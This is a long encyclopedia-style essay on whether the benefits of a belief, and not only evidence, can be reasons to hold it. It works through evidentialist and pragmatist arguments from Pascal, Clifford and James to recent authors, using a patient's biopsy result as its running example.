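# Reasons for belief: whether evidence and benefit are reasons of the same kind, and what follows for updating

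## What counts as a reason to believe something

A reason for belief is a consideration that counts in favour of believing something. Smoke over a hill is a reason to believe that something is burning there, because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Nearly all philosophers accept that such evidence gives people reasons for belief. They disagree about whether the benefits of a belief, such as comfort, are also reasons to hold it and, if so, how those reasons relate to the evidence. The dispute belongs partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to the general theory of reasons, which also covers action and feeling.

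Suppose a patient has a lump and, before any test, thinks it equally likely to be benign or malignant. She then gets a biopsy result that has probability 0.8 if the lump is malignant and 0.2 if it is benign. The result is therefore four times as likely if the lump is malignant, but it isn't conclusive. Believing that the lump is benign would spare her months of distress. What does she have reason to believe?

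The result is evidence about the lump, and the standard rule for updating lowers her confidence that it is benign from 0.5 to 0.2. The distress is not evidence about the lump, which is no more likely to be benign because believing so would help her sleep. But months of distress are a serious harm, and a harm of that size would obviously count if she were deciding whether to take a pill. Philosophers disagree about whether it can also count as a reason for belief.

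### Reasons, evidence and belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. The same distinction applies to belief. A normative reason counts in favour of an action or attitude whether or not anyone responds to it. A positive biopsy result, for example, favours believing that a lump is malignant even if the patient reads it and pushes it out of her mind. Epistemologists use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reason for which a person holds it. If two patients with the same result both believe their lumps are malignant, one because of the result and the other because she always believes the worst, only the first patient's belief is based on the result.

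In *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, Reisner (2016) reports a test from the philosopher Gilbert Harman, according to which a fact is an evidential reason to believe a claim if and only if the claim is more probable given the fact than given its absence. The biopsy result passes this test as a reason to believe that the lump is malignant. Reisner prefers to leave the account of evidence open. He also points out that some reasons connected with truth may not be evidence in the ordinary sense. For example, the belief that one has at least one belief makes itself true. The wider term "epistemic reason" covers any reason that bears on whether a belief is true, and evidence is the main case.

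A person can follow her epistemic reasons and still be wrong. If the lump is in fact benign, the patient who comes to think it malignant is mistaken, though she has responded to the result as she should. Some philosophers hold that what one ought to believe depends only on what is true, and Reisner illustrates a problem with this view. In his example, aliens use undetectable technology to manage the growth of the wheat in one field in Saskatchewan, and the crop looks ordinary under any scrutiny. If truth were the only standard, the farmer ought to believe in the aliens, although everything he could ever find out points to soil and climate. Most writers on the subject therefore appeal to evidence, which a person can at least have, even though it can mislead.

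Belief can be full belief, which is all or nothing, or credence, which is a degree of belief represented by a number between 0 and 1. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal describes full belief as a settled commitment to the truth of a claim. Someone who fully believes that there is beer in the fridge will offer a guest one without checking, while someone who only thinks it likely will look first. The patient at 0.5 has no full belief either way. She may suspend judgement, which Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, treats as an attitude of committed neutrality rather than the mere absence of belief and disbelief. Evidence shifts her credence by degrees, but the relief she wants probably depends on regarding the question as closed, as she would if she had a full belief.

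Practical reasons for belief, if there are any, come from the good or harm of holding the belief. The patient's distress would give her a prudential reason, and if her calm would also steady her children, she might have a moral one. Practical matters can affect belief in two other ways that are easy to confuse with this, but the camps described below mostly agree on both.

In what Fogal, following Quanbeck and Worsnip, calls pragmatic encroachment, practical considerations change how much justification a belief needs. If a patient falsely believed that her lump was benign, she could put off treatment, so she might need stronger evidence than usual to be justified in believing that it is. The potential harm from error would then increase the evidence she needs without itself being a reason against the belief.

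The other concerns what she does with the beliefs she has. Fogal draws on work by Soter, who argues that people have little direct control over how their beliefs form but can block a belief's usual effects on attention, planning and conversation. The patient can go to work, refuse to dwell on the result and forbid the subject at dinner. Her distress is a reason to do these things, and philosophers who deny that it is a reason to *believe* anything can agree.

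### Three questions inside one

To ask whether evidence and benefit are "reasons of the same kind" is to ask three things at once.

Some philosophers deny that there are practical reasons for belief. On their view, the patient's distress may still give her reason to wish she believed the lump was benign, or even to try to make herself believe it, but it gives her no reason to believe it. Many of them call the distress a reason of the wrong kind.

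Epistemic reasons might derive from practical ones. On this view, a biopsy result matters to what the patient should believe only because an accurate picture of her condition will help her choose a treatment or arrange her affairs. Evidence and comfort would then both count as reasons because they benefit her. Whether this view is correct is a separate question from whether practical reasons for belief exist. A philosopher can accept that comfort is a reason for belief and still hold that evidence counts whether or not the truth is useful.

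Berker's distinction between the contributory and the overall level helps clarify whether evidence and benefit can be weighed together in one verdict. At the contributory level, a person has *pro tanto* reasons for and against an option, each of which counts for something but can be outweighed by others. At the overall level, the person has decisive reason for the option, which requires it; sufficient reason, which permits it; or lacks sufficient reason, which rules it out. People commonly assume that moral and prudential reasons for action combine into an all-things-considered verdict. It is much less clear that the patient's reasons combine. Perhaps enough distress would make it right, all things considered, to believe the lump benign at a credence of 0.2. Or perhaps there are only two verdicts, one on the evidence and one on her welfare, and no further fact about which takes priority.

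Berker distinguishes interactionist pragmatists, who think that practical and epistemic reasons jointly determine an overall verdict on what to believe, from separatist pragmatists, who accept both kinds of reason but deny that any such verdict exists. Fogal defends a position between the two, on which both kinds are genuine reasons for belief but do not usually combine to determine what someone ought to believe.

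The main positions answer the three questions differently. Evidentialism, in the broad sense relevant here, is the view that only considerations bearing on truth are reasons for belief. Pragmatism is the view that there are practical reasons for belief. Moderate pragmatists accept both evidential and practical reasons. Robust pragmatists hold that evidence alone is never a reason. Their view is close to what Berker calls austere pragmatism, on which practical reasons are the only reasons for belief. Instrumentalists accept evidence as a genuine reason but think it has its authority because true belief is useful.

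| Position | Do practical reasons for belief exist? | Do epistemic reasons derive from practical ones? | Can both kinds enter one verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | No | Usually no | No, since only epistemic reasons count |
| Moderate pragmatism | Yes | Usually no | Interactionists answer yes, separatists no |
| Robust pragmatism | Yes, and they are the only reasons | No, since evidence is not a reason by itself | No, since only practical reasons count |
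| Instrumentalism | Usually yes | Yes | Usually yes, since both have one source |

The last row includes "usually" to allow for a cautious instrumentalist, who thinks the usefulness of truth supports only a general policy of following the evidence. On that view, the benefit of one particular belief, such as the patient's, need not be a reason to hold it. Robust pragmatism and instrumentalism also differ more than the table suggests. An instrumentalist can tell the patient that her biopsy result is a reason to believe the lump is malignant, and then explain why it is one, whereas a robust pragmatist will say that the result is a reason only together with some benefit of believing in line with it.

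Berker rejects practical reasons for belief but refuses the label "evidentialist". Some epistemologists think that people have a default entitlement to trust their basic faculties, such as perception, and that this entitlement does not rest on evidence. They can still reject practical reasons for belief, but "evidentialist" would misdescribe them. Other epistemologists already use "evidentialism" for the thesis that all *epistemic* reasons rest on evidence. That thesis is compatible with practical reasons for belief, and Berker notes that Richard Feldman, a self-described evidentialist, accepts such reasons. Berker calls his own side "anti-pragmatist". He dislikes "pragmatist" almost as much as "evidentialist", because it suggests benefits to the believer when the benefits might go to others, but he tolerates it. Another drawback is that the word recalls the American philosophical movement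 of the same name, some of whose members wanted to revise the notion of truth itself. Contemporary pragmatists about reasons need not share that aim.

### Pascal, Clifford and James

The best-known argument for believing something for its benefits is the wager of the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. In *Pensées*, Pascal writes that reason cannot determine whether God exists, but that everyone must bet one way or the other, because living without faith is already a bet. At even odds, he argues, staking one life to win two is a fair bet, and staking one to win three is a bet it would be foolish to refuse. The believer stakes something finite to win an infinity of happy life. An infinite prize multiplied by any ordinary chance of winning is still infinite, so betting on God is worthwhile even at very long odds.

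Pascal introduces the wager for a question that reason cannot settle, but his calculation does not depend on that. A prize of that size would outweigh strong evidence against God's existence just as easily. He also accepts that people cannot simply decide to believe, even if the argument convinces them. He advises those who cannot believe to behave as believers do, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows.

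Two centuries later the English mathematician W. K. Clifford attacked this kind of self-induced belief. He published *The Ethics of Belief* in 1877, having first presented it to the Metaphysical Society in 1876 (Oliveira, *Clifford, William Kingdon*). In it he imagines a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old and often-repaired ship. The man doubts that the ship is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself of all the voyages it has survived, trusts in Providence and talks himself into sincerely believing that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home, because the fault lies in how he got his belief (in later terminology, the basis of the belief). Clifford's general principle is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone,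 to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

This principle would apply to the patient who believed her lump was benign for the sake of comfort, although she seems to endanger only herself. Clifford replies that no belief is private. People who believe things because they are "comforting and pleasant" grow careless about truth and make their neighbours careless too, until society loses the habit of testing what it hears. Oliveira calls this a moralized version of evidentialism. It differs from the modern position because Clifford defends respect for evidence by pointing to the harm that credulity does. Someone who thought evidence mattered only because of that harm would be an instrumentalist. Clifford also allows that people must often act on probabilities when the evidence is too weak to justify belief, so the patient could book an operation without deciding whether the lump is benign.

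The American philosopher and psychologist William James replied to Clifford in an 1896 lecture, *The Will To Believe*. James argues that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims, and that Clifford puts the second above the first. A person who never believes anything makes no mistakes but also misses every truth. According to James, evidence cannot settle how much weight to give each aim, and Clifford's strictness expresses a temperament, above all a horror of being fooled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* calls James's alternative far more permissive, since it allows people in some contexts to believe on evidence they know to be insufficient.

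Summaries of James often omit the limits on this permission. He grants it only for what he calls a genuine option, a choice between two hypotheses that both strike the person as real possibilities. The person must be unable to avoid the choice, and the matter must be important, with an opportunity that will not come again. Even then, the permission applies only where the intellect cannot settle the question. James has in mind morality, religion and certain personal relations. He observes that whether another person likes me often depends on my first trusting that they do. Similarly, passengers on a train could defeat a few robbers if each believed that the rest would rise with him. Both examples are less awkward for evidentialists than they first appear, because the belief helps to make itself true, and so its effects bear on its truth.

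James is nearly as strict as Clifford about the physical world. He writes that in this domain people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and that it is almost always wiser to wait for the evidence. His reason is that scientific questions are seldom urgent. That does not fit the patient, whose question is urgent, but her case fails his other condition because evidence can settle whether a lump is malignant. She already has some evidence, and confidence will not change the tissue. James's essay therefore does not permit her to believe the lump is benign. A pragmatist who thinks her distress is a reason to believe this has to go further than James did and defend practical reasons for believing something that the evidence counts against.

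## Arguments that only evidence can be a reason for belief

Clifford condemned comfortable beliefs because of the harm they do. Recent evidentialists mostly leave the harm aside and argue that comfort cannot be a reason for belief at all. They usually start from something that any reason must be able to do, such as guide the person who has it, and try to show that the benefits of a belief cannot do it. Berker is an exception, and argues from how reasons combine. If the evidentialists are right, the patient's distress gives her no reason to believe that her lump is benign, however bad the distress becomes.

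### Believing at will

Most philosophers reject doxastic voluntarism, the view that people can believe things at will, as they can raise an arm. Reisner (2008), in *The possibility of pragmatic reasons for belief*, traces the modern discussion to Bernard Williams's essay "Deciding to Believe" (1973). Williams held that belief aims at truth, and that nobody can reach a belief by deliberating from considerations that don't bear on whether it is true.

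Logins (2022), in *An Application of the Erotetic View*, quotes Williams's example of a father whose son has almost certainly drowned. The father cannot simply decide to believe that his son is alive, so he would need a hypnotist. If he wants the belief because he wants his son to be alive, visiting a hypnotist makes no sense, since the hypnotist cannot bring the boy back. But he might be so miserable that he wants the belief whether or not it is true, and a hypnotist could give him that. Williams thinks this second project is coherent but deeply irrational.

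An older argument for evidentialism starts from this inability:

1. A person has a reason to believe something only if she can believe it for that reason.
2. No one can believe at will, and people's beliefs respond only to what they take to be evidence.
3. So no one can believe something because the belief would be beneficial.
4. So the benefits of a belief are not reasons to hold it.

In a passage that Reisner quotes, Thomas Kelly supports the first premise by comparing belief with height. Kelly is better off at his actual height than he would be two feet shorter, but nobody thinks it is more *rational* for him to be one height than another. A plausible explanation is that he has no control over his height.

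Reisner replies that no single sense of "can" makes the argument work. If "can" means "can will", premise 2 implies that nobody can believe anything in that sense, so nobody has any reasons for belief, not even evidential ones.

"Can" might instead refer to what is psychologically possible for a particular person. Reisner imagines Jim, whom a cult has irreversibly brainwashed into treating whatever scientists say as probably false. When Jim reads that a zoologist has carefully documented a new species of mammal, he cannot help concluding that no such species exists. On this reading, the zoologist's work gives Jim no reason to believe that the species exists. Similarly, if the patient were too frightened to take in her biopsy result, it would give her no reason to believe anything about her lump.

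The remaining option is physical possibility, which excludes almost nothing. A future neurologist could rewire Jim's brain so that he believed Japan was next to Ghana and kept believing it while looking at a map. Believing without evidence is therefore physically possible, so a supposed inability to do it cannot rule out practical reasons.

An evidentialist could look for an intermediate sense of "can", such as "can by ordinary reasoning". The patient can reach a belief about her lump by reasoning from the biopsy result, but apparently not from her distress. But the evidentialist would have to explain why this ability, rather than some other, determines what reasons a person has.

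### From "whether to believe it" to "whether it is true"

Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, offers such an explanation. He starts from a feature of deliberation that philosophers call transparency. Someone who wonders whether to believe that it is snowing looks out of the window. The question whether to believe a claim gives way at once to the question whether the claim is true, and the answer to the second settles the first. His argument runs as follows:

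1. A consideration is a reason for someone to believe a claim only if it can move her towards believing it in the way a premise does when she deliberates about whether to believe it.
2. In such deliberation, only considerations that she takes to bear on the truth of the claim can move her in this way.
3. The benefits of a belief do not, as such, bear on its truth.
4. So the benefits of a belief are not, as such, reasons to hold it.

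Shah defends the first premise, which he calls the deliberative constraint on reasons, by appeal to advice. It makes sense to tell someone that it would be wonderful if he jumped over the moon, but not that he has a reason to, because he could never take the advice. "Can" here means that nothing unalterable in the person's psychology prevents it. Shah's argument is more precise than the older one, but it doesn't help with Jim, whose brainwashing is unalterable. *A new argument for pragmatism?*, a reply to Shah, also argues that the constraint is a problem for evidentialists.

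A pragmatist can accept transparency and reject the constraint. Richard Foley, whom Shah discusses, imagines that someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat. You might accept that the money is a reason to believe it, but the offer would not persuade you that it is true. Foley regards this as a psychological fact that sometimes prevents people from believing what they have most reason to believe.

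Shah replies that Foley cannot explain transparency, the fact that people must find out whether a claim is true before they believe it, though not before they decide to imagine it. A universal desire for true beliefs would not explain this. Most people have other desires that are sometimes stronger, and a husband who would rather not know about his wife's affair still cannot conclude that she is faithful from the fact that the belief would please him. Nor can the explanation be that evidence alone causes human beliefs, because wishful thinking causes some of them.

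Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness, on which a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Deliberating about an attitude means applying its standards, and reasons are considerations that indicate whether the attitude would meet them. If truth is the only standard for belief, then only considerations that bear on truth can be reasons for belief, for any creature, human or not, that can ask itself what to believe. Shah allows that wishes can influence a belief unnoticed, so long as the person doesn't treat them as relevant to what to believe.

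This explanation depends on the claim that correctness determines all the reasons for and against holding a belief. Pragmatists can deny that claim while agreeing that a false belief is incorrect. A chess player has to follow the rules to make a correct move, but if a child threatens to cry at losing, the player has a reason to make a bad one. Logins reports that Barry Maguire and Jack Woods develop a view of this kind, on which believing resembles playing a game whose internal standards lack real authority. *The transparent failure of norms* (Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof, 2019) goes further and denies that a norm of truth explains transparency at all.

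#### Bad reasoning and open questions

Way (2016) is an evidentialist, but in *Two Arguments for Evidentialism* he thinks arguments like Shah's fail because people can reason badly. He imagines Carl, who believes that if God exists, believing in God will make him happy. Carl also believes that believing in God will make him happy, so he concludes that God exists. Carl commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but he has still reasoned from a benefit of a belief to the belief itself.

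Shah could answer that Carl has mistaken a benefit for evidence. The second premise would then be that nobody can reason to a belief from a consideration while consciously judging that it does not support the belief. Way thinks this is probably true. But the first premise must change to match it, so that a reason has to be able to guide someone while she consciously and correctly judges what it supports. Way sees no independent ground for such a strong requirement. A tennis player, for example, may respond well to reasons for playing a shot, even though she would miss the shot if she stopped to think about those reasons.

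Transparency also needs testing where the evidence leaves a question open. Before the biopsy, the patient's credence that the lump is benign is 0.5. When she asks herself whether it is benign, neither her evidence nor her distress settles the question, and she can suspend judgement. Logins describes moderate pragmatists who let practical reasons count only in such balanced cases, and he doubts that evidentialists would accept even this.

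In a harder case from *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief*, suspending judgement does not help. A scanner reads a player's belief about which number will appear on a screen. If she believes the number will be *n*, and *n* is greater than 0, the screen shows *n*/2 + 1. If *n* is 0 or less, it shows *n*/2 − 1. If she has no belief, it shows 16. The player knows all this. If she believes the number will be 28, the screen shows 15. The only predictions that come true are 2 and −2. If she suspends judgement, she can work out that 16 will appear, but once she believes that, the screen will show 9. If she then believes 9, it will show 5.5, and so on without ever reaching 2.

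Reisner argues that the player ought to believe either that 2 will appear or that −2 will, although she has no evidence in advance for either. If so, evidence is not the only possible reason for belief. The broader evidentialism, which admits any consideration bearing on truth, can still be true, because the reason to believe that 2 will appear is that believing it would make it true. But the case limits transparency, since the player cannot settle what to believe by first finding out which number will appear when the number depends on what she believes.

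#### Reasoning well

Way proposes a different argument, which concerns good reasoning rather than what people are able to do:

1. Reasons to believe a claim must be premises of good reasoning to that belief.
2. It is not good reasoning to move from a benefit of believing a claim to believing it.
3. So the benefits of a belief are not reasons to hold it.

In support of the first premise, Way describes three investigators who know the same facts about a crime. Holmes uses subtle but sound reasoning to identify the culprit from these facts. Watson cannot follow Holmes's reasoning but can reach the same conclusion by a fallacy, and Jones cannot reach it at all. If a reason only had to be something a person *could* reason from, the facts could be a reason for Watson but not for Jones, even though Watson's reasoning is fallacious.

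The second premise depends on Way's claim that reasoning from some premises to a belief is good only if the corresponding argument is good. "Believing that the lump is benign would spare me months of distress, so it is benign" is a bad argument, so the corresponding reasoning is bad too. Way cites Pamela Hieronymi's suggestion that reasoning is directed at a question. If so, it is natural to judge reasoning by the grounds it gives for its answer.

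Way acknowledges that a pragmatist will probably reject the link. Lee (2024), in *An Epistemic-Practical Dilemma for Evidentialism*, objects that the patient's terrible argument is theoretical, about what is the case, whereas a practical reason should be a premise of good *practical* reasoning. Reisner worries in *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* that evidentialists simply give truth-directed reasoning a privileged status. A dying man may reason that obliteration is too terrible to contemplate, so he will be reincarnated. Most people would call this bad reasoning, but a pragmatist can ask whether it is bad by every standard that matters to what the man should believe, or only by the standard of truth. Way's argument is more useful for someone who has not yet taken a side, since the link is plausible to anyone who thinks of reasoning as working out an answer.

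### Whether a belief can rest on its benefits

Kelly has a related argument about basing. Rinard (2015), in *Against the New Evidentialists*, and Logins both discuss it, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A consideration is a reason for a belief only if someone could base the belief on it.
2. If a belief persists after the person recognises that a consideration no longer holds, then, other things being equal, she did not base the belief on that consideration.
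3. Beliefs that people acquire for their benefits typically persist in this way.
4. So people do not base beliefs on their benefits, and the benefits are not reasons for belief.

Kelly imagines an agnostic who decides that she would be better off as a believer. She follows Pascal's advice, avoids unbelievers and eventually becomes convinced that God exists. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. She sees that her belief is now a liability, but she doesn't stop believing. At most, she starts trying to lose her faith. Similarly, if a hypnotist had convinced the patient that her lump was benign, and she then found a drug that kept her calm whatever she believed, she would still have the belief even though she no longer needed it.

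Rinard, who defends pragmatism, replies that ordinary reasons for doing things fail the same test. Suppose you wear wool socks to go snowshoeing because your feet were cold last time. After an hour your feet are too hot, so your reason for wearing wool has gone, but you are still wearing it until you sit down, take off your snowshoes and change. Yet comfort was surely your reason for wearing the socks. Rinard also uses the example against Shah, because comfort gets the socks onto your feet only indirectly, by leading you to form an intention, open a drawer and so on.

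An evidentialist might answer that comfort is a reason to *put on* wool socks. But comfort leads to that action only through an intention. If the test allows for an intention in between, then evidence fails it, since a biopsy result changes what the patient believes without her first intending to believe anything. The evidentialist could instead say that practical reasons are, strictly speaking, reasons for intentions. Rinard responds with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone will receive a fortune if she intends today to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She will be paid whether or not she drinks, and she knows that by tomorrow there will be no point in drinking. The money is a benefit of the intention, but it seems unable to produce the intention directly. An evidentialist could accept this and say that the money is not a reason to intend either. That position is consistent,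 but it is unlikely to persuade a pragmatist, who thinks both benefits are reasons.

Rinard's socks example suggests that a person can base something on a reason indirectly. A more basic objection is that a reason may exist even though the person cannot respond to it. The first premise rules this out, and Jim is one counterexample. In another, from Logins, a building is on fire and a woman inside does not know it. The fact that the building is on fire *and she doesn't know it* counts in favour of her checking whether she is safe. But she could never use this fact as a premise, because as soon as she learned about the fire, the second half would be false.

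Logins concludes that some reasons are premises from which a person can reason, while others help explain why she ought to do or believe something. He thinks the benefits of a belief can be reasons of the second kind but not premises for the belief, which would make both sides partly right. Evidentialists can point out that the woman fails to respond because she lacks information, whereas the patient knows all about her distress and still cannot conclude from it that her lump is benign. They could therefore restrict the condition to facts that a person knows. But Jim knows what the zoologist has reported and still can't respond to it properly, so the restriction isn't enough to defend the premise.

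### How reasons pass from one belief to another

Way's *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason* defends evidentialism from a different angle, by looking at how a reason for one attitude gives rise to reasons for others. For belief, the argument runs:

1. Evidence for a claim is also a reason to believe what the claim entails.
2. The benefits of believing a claim are not, as such, reasons to believe what it entails.
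3. The best explanation is that evidence is a reason for belief, whereas benefits are only reasons to want a belief and bring it about.
4. So the benefits of a belief are not reasons to hold it.

Suppose a second, much more accurate test strongly indicates that the patient's lump is benign. Her first result pointed towards malignancy, so if the lump is benign, that result was misleading. The second test is therefore also a reason to believe that the first was misleading. Now suppose there is no second test, but believing that the lump is benign would spare her distress. Believing that the first result was misleading might spare her none, and could even make her afraid of every later test. The benefit of the first belief does not carry over to the second.

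The benefits of a belief can give someone reason to take steps that would produce it. If believing that her lump is benign would help a patient, she has some reason to visit a hypnotist who could make her believe it. Evidence that the lump is benign gives her no such reason. We would expect this difference if benefits were reasons to bring a belief about rather than reasons to believe. Way compares incentives for attitudes to fool's gold, because they are not a kind of reason for those attitudes, just as fool's gold is not a kind of gold.

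The first premise is false as it stands, because evidence can raise the probability of a claim while lowering the probability of something the claim entails. Wright (2012), in *Warrant transmission and entitlement*, makes this point about the premises and conclusion of a valid argument. In the biopsy case, suppose the patient's initial credence of 0.5 in a benign lump is made up of 0.1 for a rare growth that looks like cancer under a microscope and 0.4 for all other benign lumps. Her result has probability 0.9 given the rare growth and 0.025 given another benign lump, which averages out at the 0.2 for benign lumps overall.

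| Kind of lump | Credence before | Probability of the result | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rare benign growth | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Other benign lump | 0.4 | 0.025 | 0.02 |

The result raises her credence in the rare growth from 0.1 to 0.18, so by Harman's test it is an evidential reason to believe she has it. Having the rare growth entails having a benign lump, but the result lowers her credence in a benign lump from 0.5 to 0.2.

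The premise is easier to defend if it concerns only evidence strong enough to justify belief. A claim is never more probable than what it entails, so evidence that makes a claim highly probable leaves anything it entails at least as probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* treats the transfer of justification from premises to conclusion by deduction as crucial to how people extend their knowledge, though philosophers dispute whether this transfer sometimes fails.

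The correction weakens the argument, because the patient's result is a reason, though a weak one, to believe that she has the rare growth, but not a reason to believe what that entails. So a reason for a belief need not be a reason for what the belief entails, and the pragmatist may say the same about distress. Ordinary practical reasons are similar. The prospect of a cure is a reason to have an operation, which entails having a wound, but the cure doesn't make a wound worth having in itself.

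Even the way benefits carry over to means can be explained differently. In Reisner's example, Jill has a ticket for a concert that admits no latecomers. She has a reason to make herself arrive on time because she has a reason to arrive on time, and she would enjoy the concert just as much if a friend carried her to the door. Reisner then imagines Geoff, an eccentric who will give Joe half his fortune if, next Tuesday, Joe believes that it is Wednesday. Geoff doesn't care how Joe comes to believe it. Reisner concludes that Joe's reason to make himself believe it derives from a reason to believe it. An evidentialist will say that it derives from a reason to *want* the belief. Both accounts fit the facts about means, so the choice between them has to rest on something else.

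### A dilemma about bringing beliefs about

Evidentialists handle such cases mainly by distinguishing believing something from making oneself believe it. Lee agrees with them that, strictly speaking, there are no practical reasons for belief, but he argues that the distinction still leaves them with a conflict they cannot resolve.

Lee adapts an example from Roderick Firth. John Doe has a 10 per cent chance of surviving an illness, but the chance would rise to 30 per cent if he believed he would recover. He ought to promote his survival, and Lee supposes that John can do so only by making himself believe he will recover. So from the practical point of view, John ought to bring the belief about. But he would probably die even if he held it, so from the epistemic point of view he ought not to hold it. Lee infers that, from the epistemic point of view, John also ought not to bring it about.

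Lee argues that an evidentialist cannot give priority to either the epistemic or the practical demand. If the epistemic demand came first, John would have to give up an effort to save his own life that infringes nobody's rights, and no one may demand this of him. Putting the practical demand first would require him to deceive himself, which he could hardly do on purpose, and the deception would tend to collapse whenever he faced the evidence again. It might also keep him from paying his debts or providing for his children. And it would be wrong to criticise him if he chose to spend his remaining time with a clear view of his condition.

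Evidentialists have a good reply to Lee's inference. They can say that epistemic standards apply to beliefs but not to actions, including the action of causing a belief. John's belief would then be epistemically bad and his decision to acquire it practically good, so there would be nothing that he both ought and ought not to do. Lee claims that this amounts to permitting John to cause the belief, but epistemic standards don't permit an action just because they don't apply to it.

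The reply still leaves a difficulty, because if John acts as he ought, he will end up with a belief he ought not to have. Reisner makes the same point about Joe and Geoff's fortune, and observes that it troubles only those who think practical and theoretical demands must fit together. An evidentialist who treats the two as separate can accept this result, but then has no advice about what John should do and believe overall.

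### Where the arguments are most open to challenge

Few people on either side think that the patient could look at her biopsy result, consider how miserable it makes her, and conclude from her misery that the lump is benign. Each argument adds a different premise to this observation. The argument from involuntary belief depends on a principle that reasons imply abilities, but no ordinary sense of "ability" gives the right result. Shah's argument depends on truth being the only standard that generates reasons for belief, since otherwise transparency could be only a limit on what people can do. Kelly's depends on the principle that a reason must be a possible basis, which the cases of Jim and the woman in the burning building put in doubt. Way's argument from transmission depends on the claim that real reasons for belief all carry over as strong evidence does, and his argument from good reasoning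 depends on the link between good reasoning and good argument.

That link is the most plausible of these additions, but it is a claim about how people ought to reason, and a convinced pragmatist can reject it. Rinard thinks neither side has an argument that can convert the other. Way hopes only to persuade people who are still undecided.

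## Arguments that benefits can be reasons for belief, and how they would be weighed

Pragmatists usually start from cases. Rinard imagines a man much like John Doe, whose chance of recovering from an illness is about 20 per cent if he believes he will survive and about 5 per cent if he doesn't. If the belief has few downsides, it is hard to deny that he has a good reason to hold it, even though his evidence is against it whether or not he does.

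Other cases involve obligations to other people. Rinard cites Berislav Marušić, who argues that nobody can sincerely promise to quit smoking without believing that she will quit. A smoker might therefore have good reason to believe she will succeed, even if she knows that most people like her fail. Rinard also cites Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller, who hold that friendship can provide reasons for belief that are unrelated to evidence, such as reasons to think well of a friend.

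Maguire and Woods (2020), in *The Game of Belief*, point out that evidentialists present their view as a necessary truth. A single possible case of a practical reason for belief, however unusual, would therefore refute it.

Evidentialists will reply that the sick man has a reason to make himself believe he will survive, not a reason to believe it. Maguire and Woods don't claim to refute this reply, and they think it is sometimes right. For example, if a madman threatens to shoot you unless you believe something, you have, in the first instance, a reason to stop him. But they see no need to redescribe every case this way if a theory can take the ordinary judgements at face value.

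### Treating belief like action

Rinard also argues more generally that the same principles govern what people should do and what they should believe, as Britt (2020) reports in *Against Equal Treatment*. On this view, if comfort is a reason to wear wool socks, it is also a reason to hold a comforting belief.

Rinard's own position is robust pragmatism, on which the benefits of a belief are the only reasons to hold it. She reaches it in two steps. The first is that if a benefit is a reason for belief in one case, it would be arbitrary to deny that it is a reason in others. A pragmatist who accepts the sick man's reason should also accept that someone has a reason to believe she can jump over a stream if the belief would improve her life, though this reason may be weak and others may outweigh it. Strong opposing evidence might defeat such a reason, but the benefit should still count as one,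 so Rinard rejects the view, which some readers find in James, that benefits count only when the evidence leaves a question open.

The second step concerns evidence. Suppose a reliable friend is picking you up at the airport and tells you he will be driving a white Toyota Camry. You clearly have a reason to believe him. Rinard explains this reason by your need to recognise the car, which is easier if your beliefs about it are true. She gives the same explanation for evidence about a shop's opening hours or a spouse's pneumonia. If the usefulness of truth can explain why evidence matters in all these cases, a pragmatist doesn't also need to claim that evidence is a reason in its own right.

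Some truths are of no practical use. For example, an ornithologist might tell you that there are black swans in Australia, where you will never go. Rinard says that you still have a reason to believe this if you are curious about birds, because you want to know the truth about them. If you were completely indifferent, and the truth could not make anyone's life even slightly better, the testimony would give you no reason to believe it. Rinard accepts this result and suspects that few such cases, if any, occur.

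Robust pragmatism and evidentialism usually imply that the patient should believe the same thing. On robust pragmatism, her biopsy result is a reason to believe that the lump is malignant because a true belief will help her choose a treatment. But suppose that her treatment will be the same either way, that no other plans depend on the answer, and that she doesn't want to know. On this view, the result then gives her no reason to believe that the lump is malignant, so her distress has no opposing reason to outweigh.

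Rinard's appeal to simplicity works only if the usefulness of truth explains every reason that evidence provides, and apparently it doesn't. Maguire and Woods discuss a case from Kelly in which someone on her way to see a whodunit hears from a friend who has seen it that the butler did it. Believing this will do her no good and will spoil the film, yet her friend's word seems to give her an excellent reason to believe it. Satisfying her curiosity doesn't make the belief useful, because she wanted to find out in the cinema. Cases like this are not rare.

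Moderate pragmatists can accept the friend's testimony as a reason. In *Epistemic Reasons for Action*, Leary favours a moderate view she calls pluralist pragmatism. She suggests that practical and epistemic reasons differ in what makes them reasons rather than in what they are reasons for. A practical reason might depend on facts about value or desire, and an epistemic reason on some connection with truth. If so, the prospect of relief from crippling anxiety can favour believing in an afterlife just as it can favour taking a pill. According to Maguire and Woods, Leary has also defended practical reasons for belief with cases in which a person's reason for believing something combines a benefit with some evidence. Such cases are a reply to the argument that nobody can base a belief on its benefits.

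### What a common scale would have to compare

Suppose someone offers the patient a large sum to believe that her lump is benign, although the biopsy result makes the probability that it is malignant 0.8. How large would the sum have to be to outweigh the result? Maguire and Woods compare this question to asking whether a balcony is longer than a minuet. Money and pain are roughly comparable, since both affect how well her life goes. But the strength of evidence depends on how probable it makes a claim, and there is no obvious rate for exchanging probability for money.

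Separatist pragmatists conclude that evidence and benefit are not weighed against each other but give two separate verdicts. In *Doxastic Dilemmas and Epistemic Blame*, Schmidt (2024) calls this division the traditional view.

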